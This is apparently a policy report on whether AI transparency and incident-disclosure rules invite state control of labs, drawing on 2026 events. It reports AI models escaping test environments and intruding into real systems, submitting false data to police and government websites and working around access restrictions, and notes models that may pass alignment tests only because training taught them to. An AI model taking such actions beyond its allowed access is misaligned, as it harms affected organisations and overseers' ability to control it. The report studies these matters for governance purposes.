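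The legal basis was export control, which normally stops companies from selling sensitive goods abroad. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". This let the Commerce Department take a product away from hundreds of millions of people with a letter, without seizing anything or passing a law. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had previously forced a company to suspend general access to a model.

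The government acted on a report from Amazon, whose cloud service hosts Anthropic's models. According to CyberScoop, Amazon sent officials the report after its security researchers got past Fable's filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic wrote that this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick.

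No transparency rule required Amazon to report this. By Anthropic's account, nothing had happened that would count as an incident under California's law, because nobody had been harmed. The case shows how much a government can learn from a lab's business partners, who may also be its competitors. A duty that covers only labs would still leave their partners free to pass on information.

The government had also seen Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic wrote that American and British officials, along with private testers, had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's filters in the weeks before the launch. This early access did not prevent the shutdown, which is evidence against the hope that regular disclosure will calm officials by sparing them surprises. However, the officials who received Amazon's report may not have been the ones who had tested the model, and a better-organised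 government might have asked its own testers first.

The reasons officials gave also changed. Ball said in the interview that they eventually pointed to Anthropic's decision to give SK Telecom, a South Korean company, access to its restricted model. Ball thought the government's reaction mixed real security concerns with inexperience and politics. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had also resisted earlier requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

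On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it lifted the controls entirely. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the commerce secretary wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required". Users got Fable 5 back on 1 July with tighter filters, which passed some routine coding work to a weaker model.

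In return, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models and to set up research teams to work on the government's concerns. Anthropic had commercial reasons to agree. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that buyers of those shares would worry about a government that could switch off the company's products at will.

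So the government gained lasting influence over a lab's releases in less than three weeks, without owning any of the lab. This slowed AI development a little. Customers lost the model, and some of Anthropic's own researchers would have lost it too. Ball later predicted in an essay that the government's approach would break the industry in three to six months, because investors had paid for data centres on the assumption of a worldwide market. General access soon returned, so the forecast was never properly tested.

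Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. In its view, the Fable order met none of these conditions. Under the law Anthropic wanted, a report about a dangerous model would start a known procedure instead of an improvised one. That might make disclosure safer for labs, but it would also give the state a permanent power that it had so far used only once.

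### Offers of public ownership

On 1 June Senator Bernie Sanders argued in the *New York Times* for a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in each of the largest AI companies. The shares would go into a national fund, and the government could block company decisions that might harm Americans. This was the only proposal in these months that would clearly amount to nationalisation, because the state would hold a large share of each lab and have a legal say in its main decisions.

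Trump's version was much softer. On 5 June he told reporters that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, which would then "like it better". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested something similar to the administration in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company proposed a "Public Wealth Fund", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The labs would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. Anthropic wasn't in talks about joining.

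In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) described such deals as the president demanding a cut in return for leaving companies alone. According to the reports of the offer, OpenAI hoped to ease political pressure, which is close to Techdirt's description.

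Hardly any of this depended on what the labs' models could do. The administration had already taken stakes in Intel and US Steel without any report of a dangerous technology. But even a non-voting stake could give the government a financial reason to favour fast growth, because a fund that pays dividends to voters does better when the companies do. That incentive seems weak at 5 percent and stronger at 50, though Sanders wants the larger stake partly so that the state can block company actions.

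### Did the labs' own warnings invite this?

Sacks opposed the Sanders bill but admitted that it appealed even to conservatives, which he blamed on AI executives who had talked up the technology's dangers without explaining its benefits. "I could almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax," he wrote (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He feared that nationalisation would hasten a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun, and that officials would use a state AI to watch citizens and shape their beliefs.

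The warnings Sacks had in mind were mostly about jobs. Altman and Amodei had predicted severe job losses and had since begun to retreat from those claims. Trump's remark that people would like AI better if they owned some of it supports the idea that public fear was driving the proposals. But executives made these predictions in interviews and essays, and a law requiring labs to report the results of hacking tests would not have prompted or prevented them.

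The Cairo Review makes a similar charge about security, arguing that the more lab leaders compare AI to nuclear weapons, the more they strengthen the case for state control. It contrasts them with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who has said that he recommends his company's chips to his family but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody. Huang sells the chips, so he has an interest in keeping governments relaxed about them.

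Mythos fits this second charge better. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also dates the latest calls for nationalisation partly to Anthropic's warning that the model was too powerful to release. But the warning was apparently true, and it makes more sense to blame a lab for exaggerating than for reporting what it found. A lab that kept quiet about such a model, or released it as an ordinary product, might have faced much harsher treatment once someone used it in an attack.

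R Street opposes both outright public ownership and smaller public stakes, which it calls "soft" nationalisation, a term this report uses differently. Its main argument is that competing firms innovate by trying different things to discover what works, and that some of today's leading labs were unknown a few years ago. It argues that officials who part-owned a few labs would favour those firms and their methods, and that the firms would focus on pleasing officials.

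R Street's historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set American airlines' routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help reform it, concluded that the board served the airlines so faithfully that the only remedy was to abolish it. R Street also cites US Steel to show the power that even a small stake can give. The government used its special share in the company to stop the closure of an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

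If R Street is right that a nationalised lab would fall behind on innovation, then nationalisation wouldn't speed up AI development, and the last step of the worry about transparency fails. People who fear a faster race could find that reassuring, though R Street means it as a warning. The argument fits a mature, wasteful monopoly better than a crash programme with a single goal and a large budget, since the airline board had no reason to hurry. R Street's concerns about censorship don't depend on how fast a state lab would be.

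### How well the escalation model fits

The escalation that the Cairo Review expects has four stages:

1. **Visibility:** the state learns what labs are doing through model tests, incident reports and lists of computing clusters.
2. **Conditional permission:** officials get a say over who may use risky models and on what terms, and perhaps access to training runs.
3. **Operational integration:** labs do classified work, the armed forces depend on their models, and the government directs some of their computing power.
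4. **Seizure:** the state takes over, but only if the earlier stages disappoint it or a crisis strikes.

The events of 2026 match the descriptions of the first three stages quite well. They match the order badly.

| Event | Stage it resembles | Government's main motive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on classified networks, before February | Operational integration | Security |
| Supply-chain label, March | None, since the military expelled the lab | Security, in the sense of unrestricted military use |
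| NSA use of Mythos, from April | Operational integration | Security |
| Objection to more Mythos users, April | Conditional permission | Security, and probably the government's own supply |
| Executive order, June | Visibility, with some conditional permission | Security |
| Controls on Fable 5, June | Conditional permission | Security, with a safety argument about misuse |
| Talk of public shares, June and July | None | Revenue and popularity |

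The military was using Claude on classified systems well before the June order set up regular testing. Washington had dropped compulsory reporting in January 2025. It then sought closer ties with the labs because it wanted to use their models, and asked to examine new ones systematically only after Mythos. This counts against the view that reporting rules start the process of integration, because there was no federal reporting rule in this case.

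The process also went backwards at times. The Fable controls lasted 18 days, and a judge blocked the wider bans on Anthropic. The Cairo Review article predicts that each dispute will produce demands for new powers, and the president did set up an AI task force in October. But a prediction of more control in the long run is consistent with almost any short-term reversal, which makes it hard to test. The article was also written after the Pentagon dispute, Mythos and the start of the Fable affair, so those events aren't independent evidence for it.

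The essay is more useful as a list of the tools officials will use when a lab says no: purchasing power, export controls, secrecy rules and the Defense Production Act. By the end of June the government had used the first two and threatened to use the last. The government never came near the fourth stage, and Ball thinks it won't. He accepts that it could commandeer the labs' computing power, but argues that the state needs the labs' skills as much as the labs need its permission. And if every bank and university depends on AI, many powerful people will object to a seizure.

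Mythos and Fable 5 are the only two cases in which officials reacted to news of a model's hacking ability, and neither led to a takeover. If such news led to a takeover 5 percent of the time, there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing none in two cases. If it did so 20 percent of the time, the chance would still be 64 percent. Two cases in a few months therefore make a high risk somewhat less likely, but they don't show that the risk is low.

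Fear that AI might escape human control, one of the main reasons for having transparency rules, had little visible influence on the government. The June order's tests covered only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. Officials mostly wanted to use the models or keep them from enemies. Evidence that a lab couldn't control its own model might have led them to slow AI development, but very little of what influenced them was of that kind.

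No state programme existed in these months to speed up AI, but pressure from abroad may yet do so. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the NSA as proof that American labs serve the American state. The US government also turned off a model that foreign companies were using, with about 90 minutes' notice by Ball's account, after Ball had spent months assuring foreign officials that it would never do this. Other governments now have a good reason to pay for leading models of their own, or to use Chinese ones that nobody can switch off.

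## September to December 2026: the White House accord, the task force and incident reports

In the first half of 2026, American officials were alarmed mostly by evidence that AI could hack. That summer, labs also began to report that their own models had escaped from tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, OpenAI paused parts of its work on new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

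In theory, news like this should make a race less attractive. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a higher risk of losing control was enough to stop a government that cared only about its own survival from racing. The US government had a chance to react that way in the months after July.

### Labs ask for outside restraint

In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling it up at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. Axios reports that people at the labs are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the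 whole field, because they don't think a lab can safely slow down alone.

A lab that asks for this accepts that the state should have some say over how fast it works, which could make later state control easier to justify. But these people wanted limits on everybody, which would slow development without changing who owns the labs.

The administration did not want a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause," because the Chinese wouldn't, and if they pulled ahead on AI "nothing else matters". PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the same reluctance in Congress. In 2013, Brian Tomasik's friend had feared that officials who heard about a danger would think first of the rival. That reaction did not lead to a state programme, though. Bessent wanted to let the companies carry on, and a government has little reason to intervene if it thinks its companies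 are winning.

Some people doubted that the labs were sincere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals to require outside audits. Dean Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and that he wanted one.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause called for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. They also asked Congress to leave the states free to go further. They described the risks as catastrophic and plausibly existential, but did not ask for public ownership.

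### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and several cabinet members had lunch with technology executives at the White House on 29 September. Trump and executives from six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House published the same day. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists the six companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

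The one-page accord has four points on internal controls and outside review. Labs are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and give the responsible staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outsiders are to assess the labs, though the audit requirements are broad. An independent committee of each lab's board is to review internal reports on how the controls are working.

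Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes the accord's central principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories added that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. For now, the accord has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding". When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he said they were "outstanding people". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

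Under the accord, a lab's internal reports go to a committee of its own board, and the four points as Duball describes them give no official a right to see anything. A lab in Northgate's position could comply fully without telling the defence ministry about its hacking model. The accord therefore adds very little to the risk of nationalisation, but it also does little to help outsiders find out what a lab is doing.

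At the press briefing, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the developers were "moving together as one". The companies had agreed on a set of principles but were still competing for customers, chips and staff, and nothing in the four points would pool their computing power or research.

### The bill that one senator stopped

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass a bill making safety reviews compulsory. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

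The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Labs would have had to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have had 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

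Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He was working on his own bill about catastrophic risks with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. Earlier that month, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted the power to stop dangerous releases and to override state AI laws. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

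An earlier Warner bill would have done much more to realise the fears about disclosure. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises it as requiring labs to give the National Security Agency, the country's main hacking agency, their model weights and details of how to run them at least 21 days before a model goes on the market. A lab that refused would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. The bill's text, from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), defines a frontier model by whether it performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Northgate's model would qualify however little computing power was used to build it.

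The September bill moved the first look at a new model to a civilian department, which would get access to the model instead of its weights. Warner told the Senate he had pared the bill down as far as possible. The change shows that legislators can ask for early testing without giving the model to the military. Going by the published summaries, neither version limits what the rest of the government could do with the findings.

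| Measure | Who learns about the models | What they get | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's first bill | National Security Agency | Weights and technical details, 21 days before sale | Introduced |
| Warner's September bill | Board in the Commerce Department | Access 45 days before release, and incident reports | Blocked |
| Joint Commitment | Outside assessors and a committee of the lab's board | Assessments and internal reports on controls | Signed, without penalties |
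| Task force's reporting system | Federal officials | Warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems | Planned |

Not all Republicans opposed compulsory testing. Roll Call notes that Josh Hawley, whose 2025 bill had asked for a study of nationalisation, used a *Washington Post* article on 29 September to call for compulsory tests before release, on national security grounds. He also planned a bill on the liability of AI companies. Even after the summer's incidents, Hawley was pursuing ordinary regulation through testing and lawsuits rather than a government takeover.

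### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force and called it the Super Intelligence Force. Five days earlier, he had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stan reports that the task force has no statutory authority or budget, and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The vice president, the defence secretary, the Treasury secretary and David Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities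 and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

The 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They therefore end on 12 February 2027. At the meeting, members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, they did not discuss any new laws or rules.

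The science advisers' third subject, whether labs can control their models, is a small change from the June executive order, whose tests covered only hacking. Models had escaped over the summer, so it would have been strange to leave control out. But reporting on it is still far from deciding to slow AI development.

Michael will build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems. This system is the closest thing to a transparency rule in the task force's work. Michael also wrote the Pentagon's case for declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Labs using the system would be reporting their problems to the Pentagon, which buys AI, wants fewer restrictions on it and has already punished one supplier.

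Northgate's report had to pass through a safety office first, but here a defence official is designing the reporting system from the start, and an intelligence official chairs the body behind it. Labs reported to the Commerce Department under Biden's order, so the federal government has moved incident reporting closer to the people most likely to want a powerful model for themselves.

Incident reports describe failures, but reports of hacking also reveal what a model can do. If a lab reports that its model intruded into a real company, readers learn that the model can break into real companies. The Hugging Face incident frightened people partly because it was an impressive piece of hacking. A defence official would learn far less about a model's abilities from a report that it gave someone bad medical advice.

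The task force cannot legally make a lab report anything, but its leaders could put pressure on labs through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped from tests, and Stan expected formal demands within weeks. A lab that ignored Michael's system might draw scrutiny from Ferguson's commission or lose favour with the Pentagon. The system also has no legal guarantee of its own about how officials may use the reports, which could affect how much labs choose to include.

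### How one disclosure reached the task force

Anthropic's reports let us trace information from a lab to the government and see what resulted. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which a model might have had internet access. It found three cases in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

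While assembling records for METR in August, Anthropic found more tests with internet access, including a fourth intrusion, from January, that the earlier search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four cases the model's instructions had given it the false impression that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. It used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had picked out, and found no other case as serious.

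The October disclosure concerned milder behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around access restrictions, or evaded limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request, and judged the real-world impact minimal. It briefed the White House and notified each agency before publishing.

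| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | A Claude model gets into an outside organisation's systems during a test |
| July | In a separate case, a model submits false information to a city police website |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first three intrusion cases |
| August | Anthropic finds the January intrusion |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the January case, having notified those affected |
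| 9 October | Anthropic publishes the actions on government and other websites |
| Week of 12 October | The task force's leaders warn the labs about late reporting |
| 15 October | The task force holds its first official meeting |

*Fortune* reported the July case in October. The Philadelphia police, whose website was involved, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The task force's leaders also told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to Stan, the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which fits the description of a sensitive form on a government website.

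The official response therefore moved towards tighter reporting. The leaders complained that they had heard too late, but none suggested that the government should own Anthropic or direct its research. As far as the White House account shows, they did not make earlier notice a requirement either.

About seven months passed between the January intrusion and its discovery, and at most six weeks between discovery and publication. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the total delay of about eight months by only a few weeks. The rest of the delay came from not looking for the intrusion, or from looking in the wrong records.

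Anthropic made the October disclosure by choice. California's transparency law would probably not have required it, because nobody was hurt and the actions seem to fall well short of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's law was not yet in force. But Anthropic was under investigation by then and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to release the news before someone else did.

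The October case is a fairly weak test of the worry, because a defence official would gain little from learning that a model can fill in a form it shouldn't. The intrusions published in July and September mattered more strategically, but they led to no visible attempt to take over a lab either. OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic's three, Mythos and Fable 5 make six alarming pieces of news without a takeover. If each carried a 5 percent risk of a takeover, the chance of seeing none would be 74 percent. At 20 percent each, it would be 26 percent. A high risk therefore looks less plausible than before, but the six were hardly independent trials, because the same few officials reacted to all of them.

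### Calls for nationalisation and Trump's answer

Spencer Ackerman demanded nationalisation at the end of October and published a second article on 2 November rejecting any bailout. Ackerman wanted the American left to get used to talking about taking industries from their owners, and proposed using the Defense Production Act to do it. Some readers had taken the first article as a plan to pay the companies off, and one pointed to the large sums France paid for its nationalisations in the 1980s. Ackerman replied that the owners should get nothing.

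The law is a serious obstacle to this, because the Act no longer lets the government take property, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate the owners if it took any.

Ackerman's article quotes Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, so warnings from inside the labs contributed to a call for seizure. But Ackerman also complains that most people "have no visibility into the labs" and can't tell whether their staff are building something deadly or exaggerating to sell shares. Keeping quiet would not remove that suspicion, but better public information might weaken or strengthen Ackerman's argument, depending on what it showed.

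The calls for seizure came from outside the administration, and Trump was taking a different approach. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

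That makes a takeover by statute unlikely while he is president. It is weaker evidence against informal control, because the same administration had switched off Fable 5 with a letter in June while praising light regulation. An official can dislike general rules and still be willing to pressure a particular company. The absence of rules may even make soft nationalisation easier, since a lab has no procedure to invoke.

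The labs' finances also make state ownership less likely. Once pension funds and ordinary savers own shares in a lab, seizing it without payment would take money from many voters. A share sale also leads a company to tell investors about risks it might otherwise have kept private. Duball cites a Reuters report on the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products.

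### Talks with China, and December

A state project to race China needs a government that thinks racing is the best response, but in the autumn the two countries were at least talking. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for exchanging information about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

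Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, and there are no inspections to check compliance. Such a promise will not reassure a defence ministry that fears falling behind, so the talks are only mild evidence against a future race.

The incident channel could matter more for disclosure rules, because officials can pass on only what they know. Reports from American labs might help Washington assure Beijing that an escaped model was an accident and not an attack. Beijing might also learn how capable the model was. The message could calm China or frighten it into backing its own labs harder, depending on how much technical detail it included.

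On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute published a result very similar to the one in Northgate's report. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start. Unlike Northgate's report, this one was public, so OpenAI's customers and critics could read it at the same time as the Pentagon. By 5 December, neither the US nor the British government had visibly moved to take control of OpenAI because of it, though the Northgate ministry took about two months to make its demand.

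## How disclosure rules change labs' incentives, and how to draft them

Labs control most of what goes into a disclosure. A lab that fears a takeover has reason to make its models look less capable to officials, while one that wants government money has reason to make them look more capable. Neither wants to show officials that it can't control its models, because that would invite intervention and put the government off as a customer. But evidence of poor control is the evidence most likely to make a government slow down, so a badly drafted rule could leave officials with many reasons to want a model and little information about its dangers.

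### Vague, late and missing reports

There is good evidence that labs report vaguely. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The evaluator METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

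METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has the same problem on a larger scale. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Readers can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

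Anthropic said it left things out because of competition, which would have been a reason to do so even without a transparency rule or fear of the state. So these cases show that labs leave things out, but not that the threat of a takeover makes them do it.

The evidence that labs play down dangers is weaker. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A lab that decides whether it has crossed its own threshold has an interest in the answer. But this case was borderline, and Anthropic had given METR the private data that let it disagree, which a company determined to hide something would probably not have done.

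Labs also report late, as Anthropic's October disclosure showed. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't cover incidents a lab hasn't found, and it may reward a lab for looking less carefully. A rule could require labs to search their records at fixed intervals and reduce the penalty for a lab that finds an old incident itself and reports it quickly.

The idea that labs would record less is conjecture. Biden's order gave them an opportunity to do so, since it covered only tests that a company chose to run, but no public evidence shows that any lab skipped a test to avoid reporting the results. The best evidence comes from another field, cybersecurity. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods reported in 2023 that lawyers handling data breaches often tell investigators not to write a final report, partly so that nobody can use it against the company in court.

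AI labs need detailed logs to train and repair their models, so they would probably keep them even under disclosure rules. They could more easily do without the memos in which researchers explain what the logs mean, but those memos would be much more useful than the logs to an official trying to judge whether a model is dangerous.

### Labs that want a state role

A lab can also respond to disclosure by presenting its work as a national asset. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law in June 2026, in the same week as Trump's executive order. In a line-by-line commentary, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) notes that the blueprint opens by discussing AI that speeds up its own development. In Khan's view, this opening makes AI policy a national security matter, in which the state takes on most of the work and the leading labs become "indispensable partners rather than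 regulated parties".

That is fair evidence of the framing, but weaker evidence of a wish to escape regulation, because the blueprint also proposes compulsory testing before release, yearly audits and liability for severe harm. However, the government's testers could not block a release, and a lab could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse a release. So two labs with much the same disclosure duties asked for quite different relationships with the state.

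Labs seek government contracts. Several have signed deals with the Pentagon, and Anthropic put engineers in the National Security Agency. But companies want large customers anyway, and nothing suggests that a reporting duty led to these deals. The idea that a lab would use a compulsory report to advertise is conjecture, though it would be easy to do. Northgate could spend three pages promoting its hacking result and leave its weak controls for an appendix.

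No lab's public conduct shows that it supports a merger it would lead. The clearest example of a lab that does is the fictional OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, which takes over its rivals' computing power with the president's help. In the nearest real document, its 2018 charter, OpenAI instead promised to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it.

Still, a leading lab would have a motive to seek a state-backed merger, which could bring it chips and researchers that competition law might stop it from buying. If every lab had to report the same test scores in the same format, officials could see which one to build a national project around, and a lab that wanted that position would have a reason to score highly on tests of dangerous abilities. Comparable scores are also useful for safety, so this is a reason to be careful about who sees the full ranking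 rather than to abolish it.

### Choosing who reads the reports

The main drafting choices differ in how much they help safety and how much they might encourage a government takeover of labs. Nobody has measured either effect, so the ratings below are judgements based on the cases so far.

| Drafting choice | Safety value | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian safety office reads the reports | High if it has technical staff | Fairly low, unless it forwards them |
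| Security agency reads the reports | High for hacking and theft, lower for loss of control | High |
| Public summary | High, because outsiders can check it | Low for a quiet takeover, higher for one by new law |
| Private full report | High, because a regulator can see what the lab left out of the summary | Depends on who else can get it |
| Test results and control failures | High | Moderate, because results advertise abilities |
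| Technical methods | Moderate, and mostly for experts | Moderate, and a leak also helps rivals |
| Purpose limit | Small, though labs may be franker | Somewhat lower |
| Independent assessors | High if they have real access | Fairly low, because most of the detail stays out of government |

The best-known example of carefully choosing who reads disclosures comes from American aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

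The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names before it warns others about a hazard. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

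The system works partly because NASA can't punish the people who write to it. An AI reporting office would also need to have no power to punish, and to be independent of any part of the state that wants to own or use a powerful model. The Commerce Department houses the government's civilian AI testers, but it is less neutral than that role suggests. In 2024 it wanted reports partly to judge whether AI development needed stimulating, and in 2026 it sent the letter that took Fable 5 offline. A separate office with its own staff and budget would be safer.

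Anonymity would work much less well in AI because there are only a few leading labs, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. Aviation reports are also voluntary, so they reveal hazards but not how common those hazards are. For AI, it makes more sense to require reports of serious incidents and add a protected voluntary channel where individual employees can report near misses.

A civilian office also needs people who understand what they read. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should learn now to collect, analyse and share information about advanced AI, while avoiding heavy regulation. They think a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. This is a good argument for reporting rules, given the danger of a government being caught by surprise. But they also want institutions with flexible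 powers, and people who fear a takeover would especially dislike an office with both detailed reports and broad powers. A legislature could avoid this by giving the reports to one body and the emergency powers to another.

### What to put in public

Northgate could publish a short summary on the day it files its private report. The summary might state that the model broke into a defended test network without human help, how often it succeeded, and whether it stayed within its instructions. It would leave out the unfixed software flaws, which Northgate would send only to the companies that could fix them. Critics would then learn about the model as soon as the defence ministry did.

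Labs should report failures of control in more detail than abilities. The office receiving the reports can decide that a model needs better safeguards once it knows that the model's hacking ability passed a set threshold, without seeing a demonstration of its military value. But to judge whether the safeguards work, the office needs to know how they failed. A report on a model that escaped by hacking would describe both a failure of control and an ability, so no reporting form can separate the two completely.

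Technical methods are different because, like the Smyth Report, they can help rivals catch up without any takeover, so Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions is reasonable. But redactions force outsiders to take more on trust, which is an unusually serious problem in AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests when training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the agreed accounting standards that a bank's auditor relies on, so their verdicts are hard to judge without the evidence behind them.

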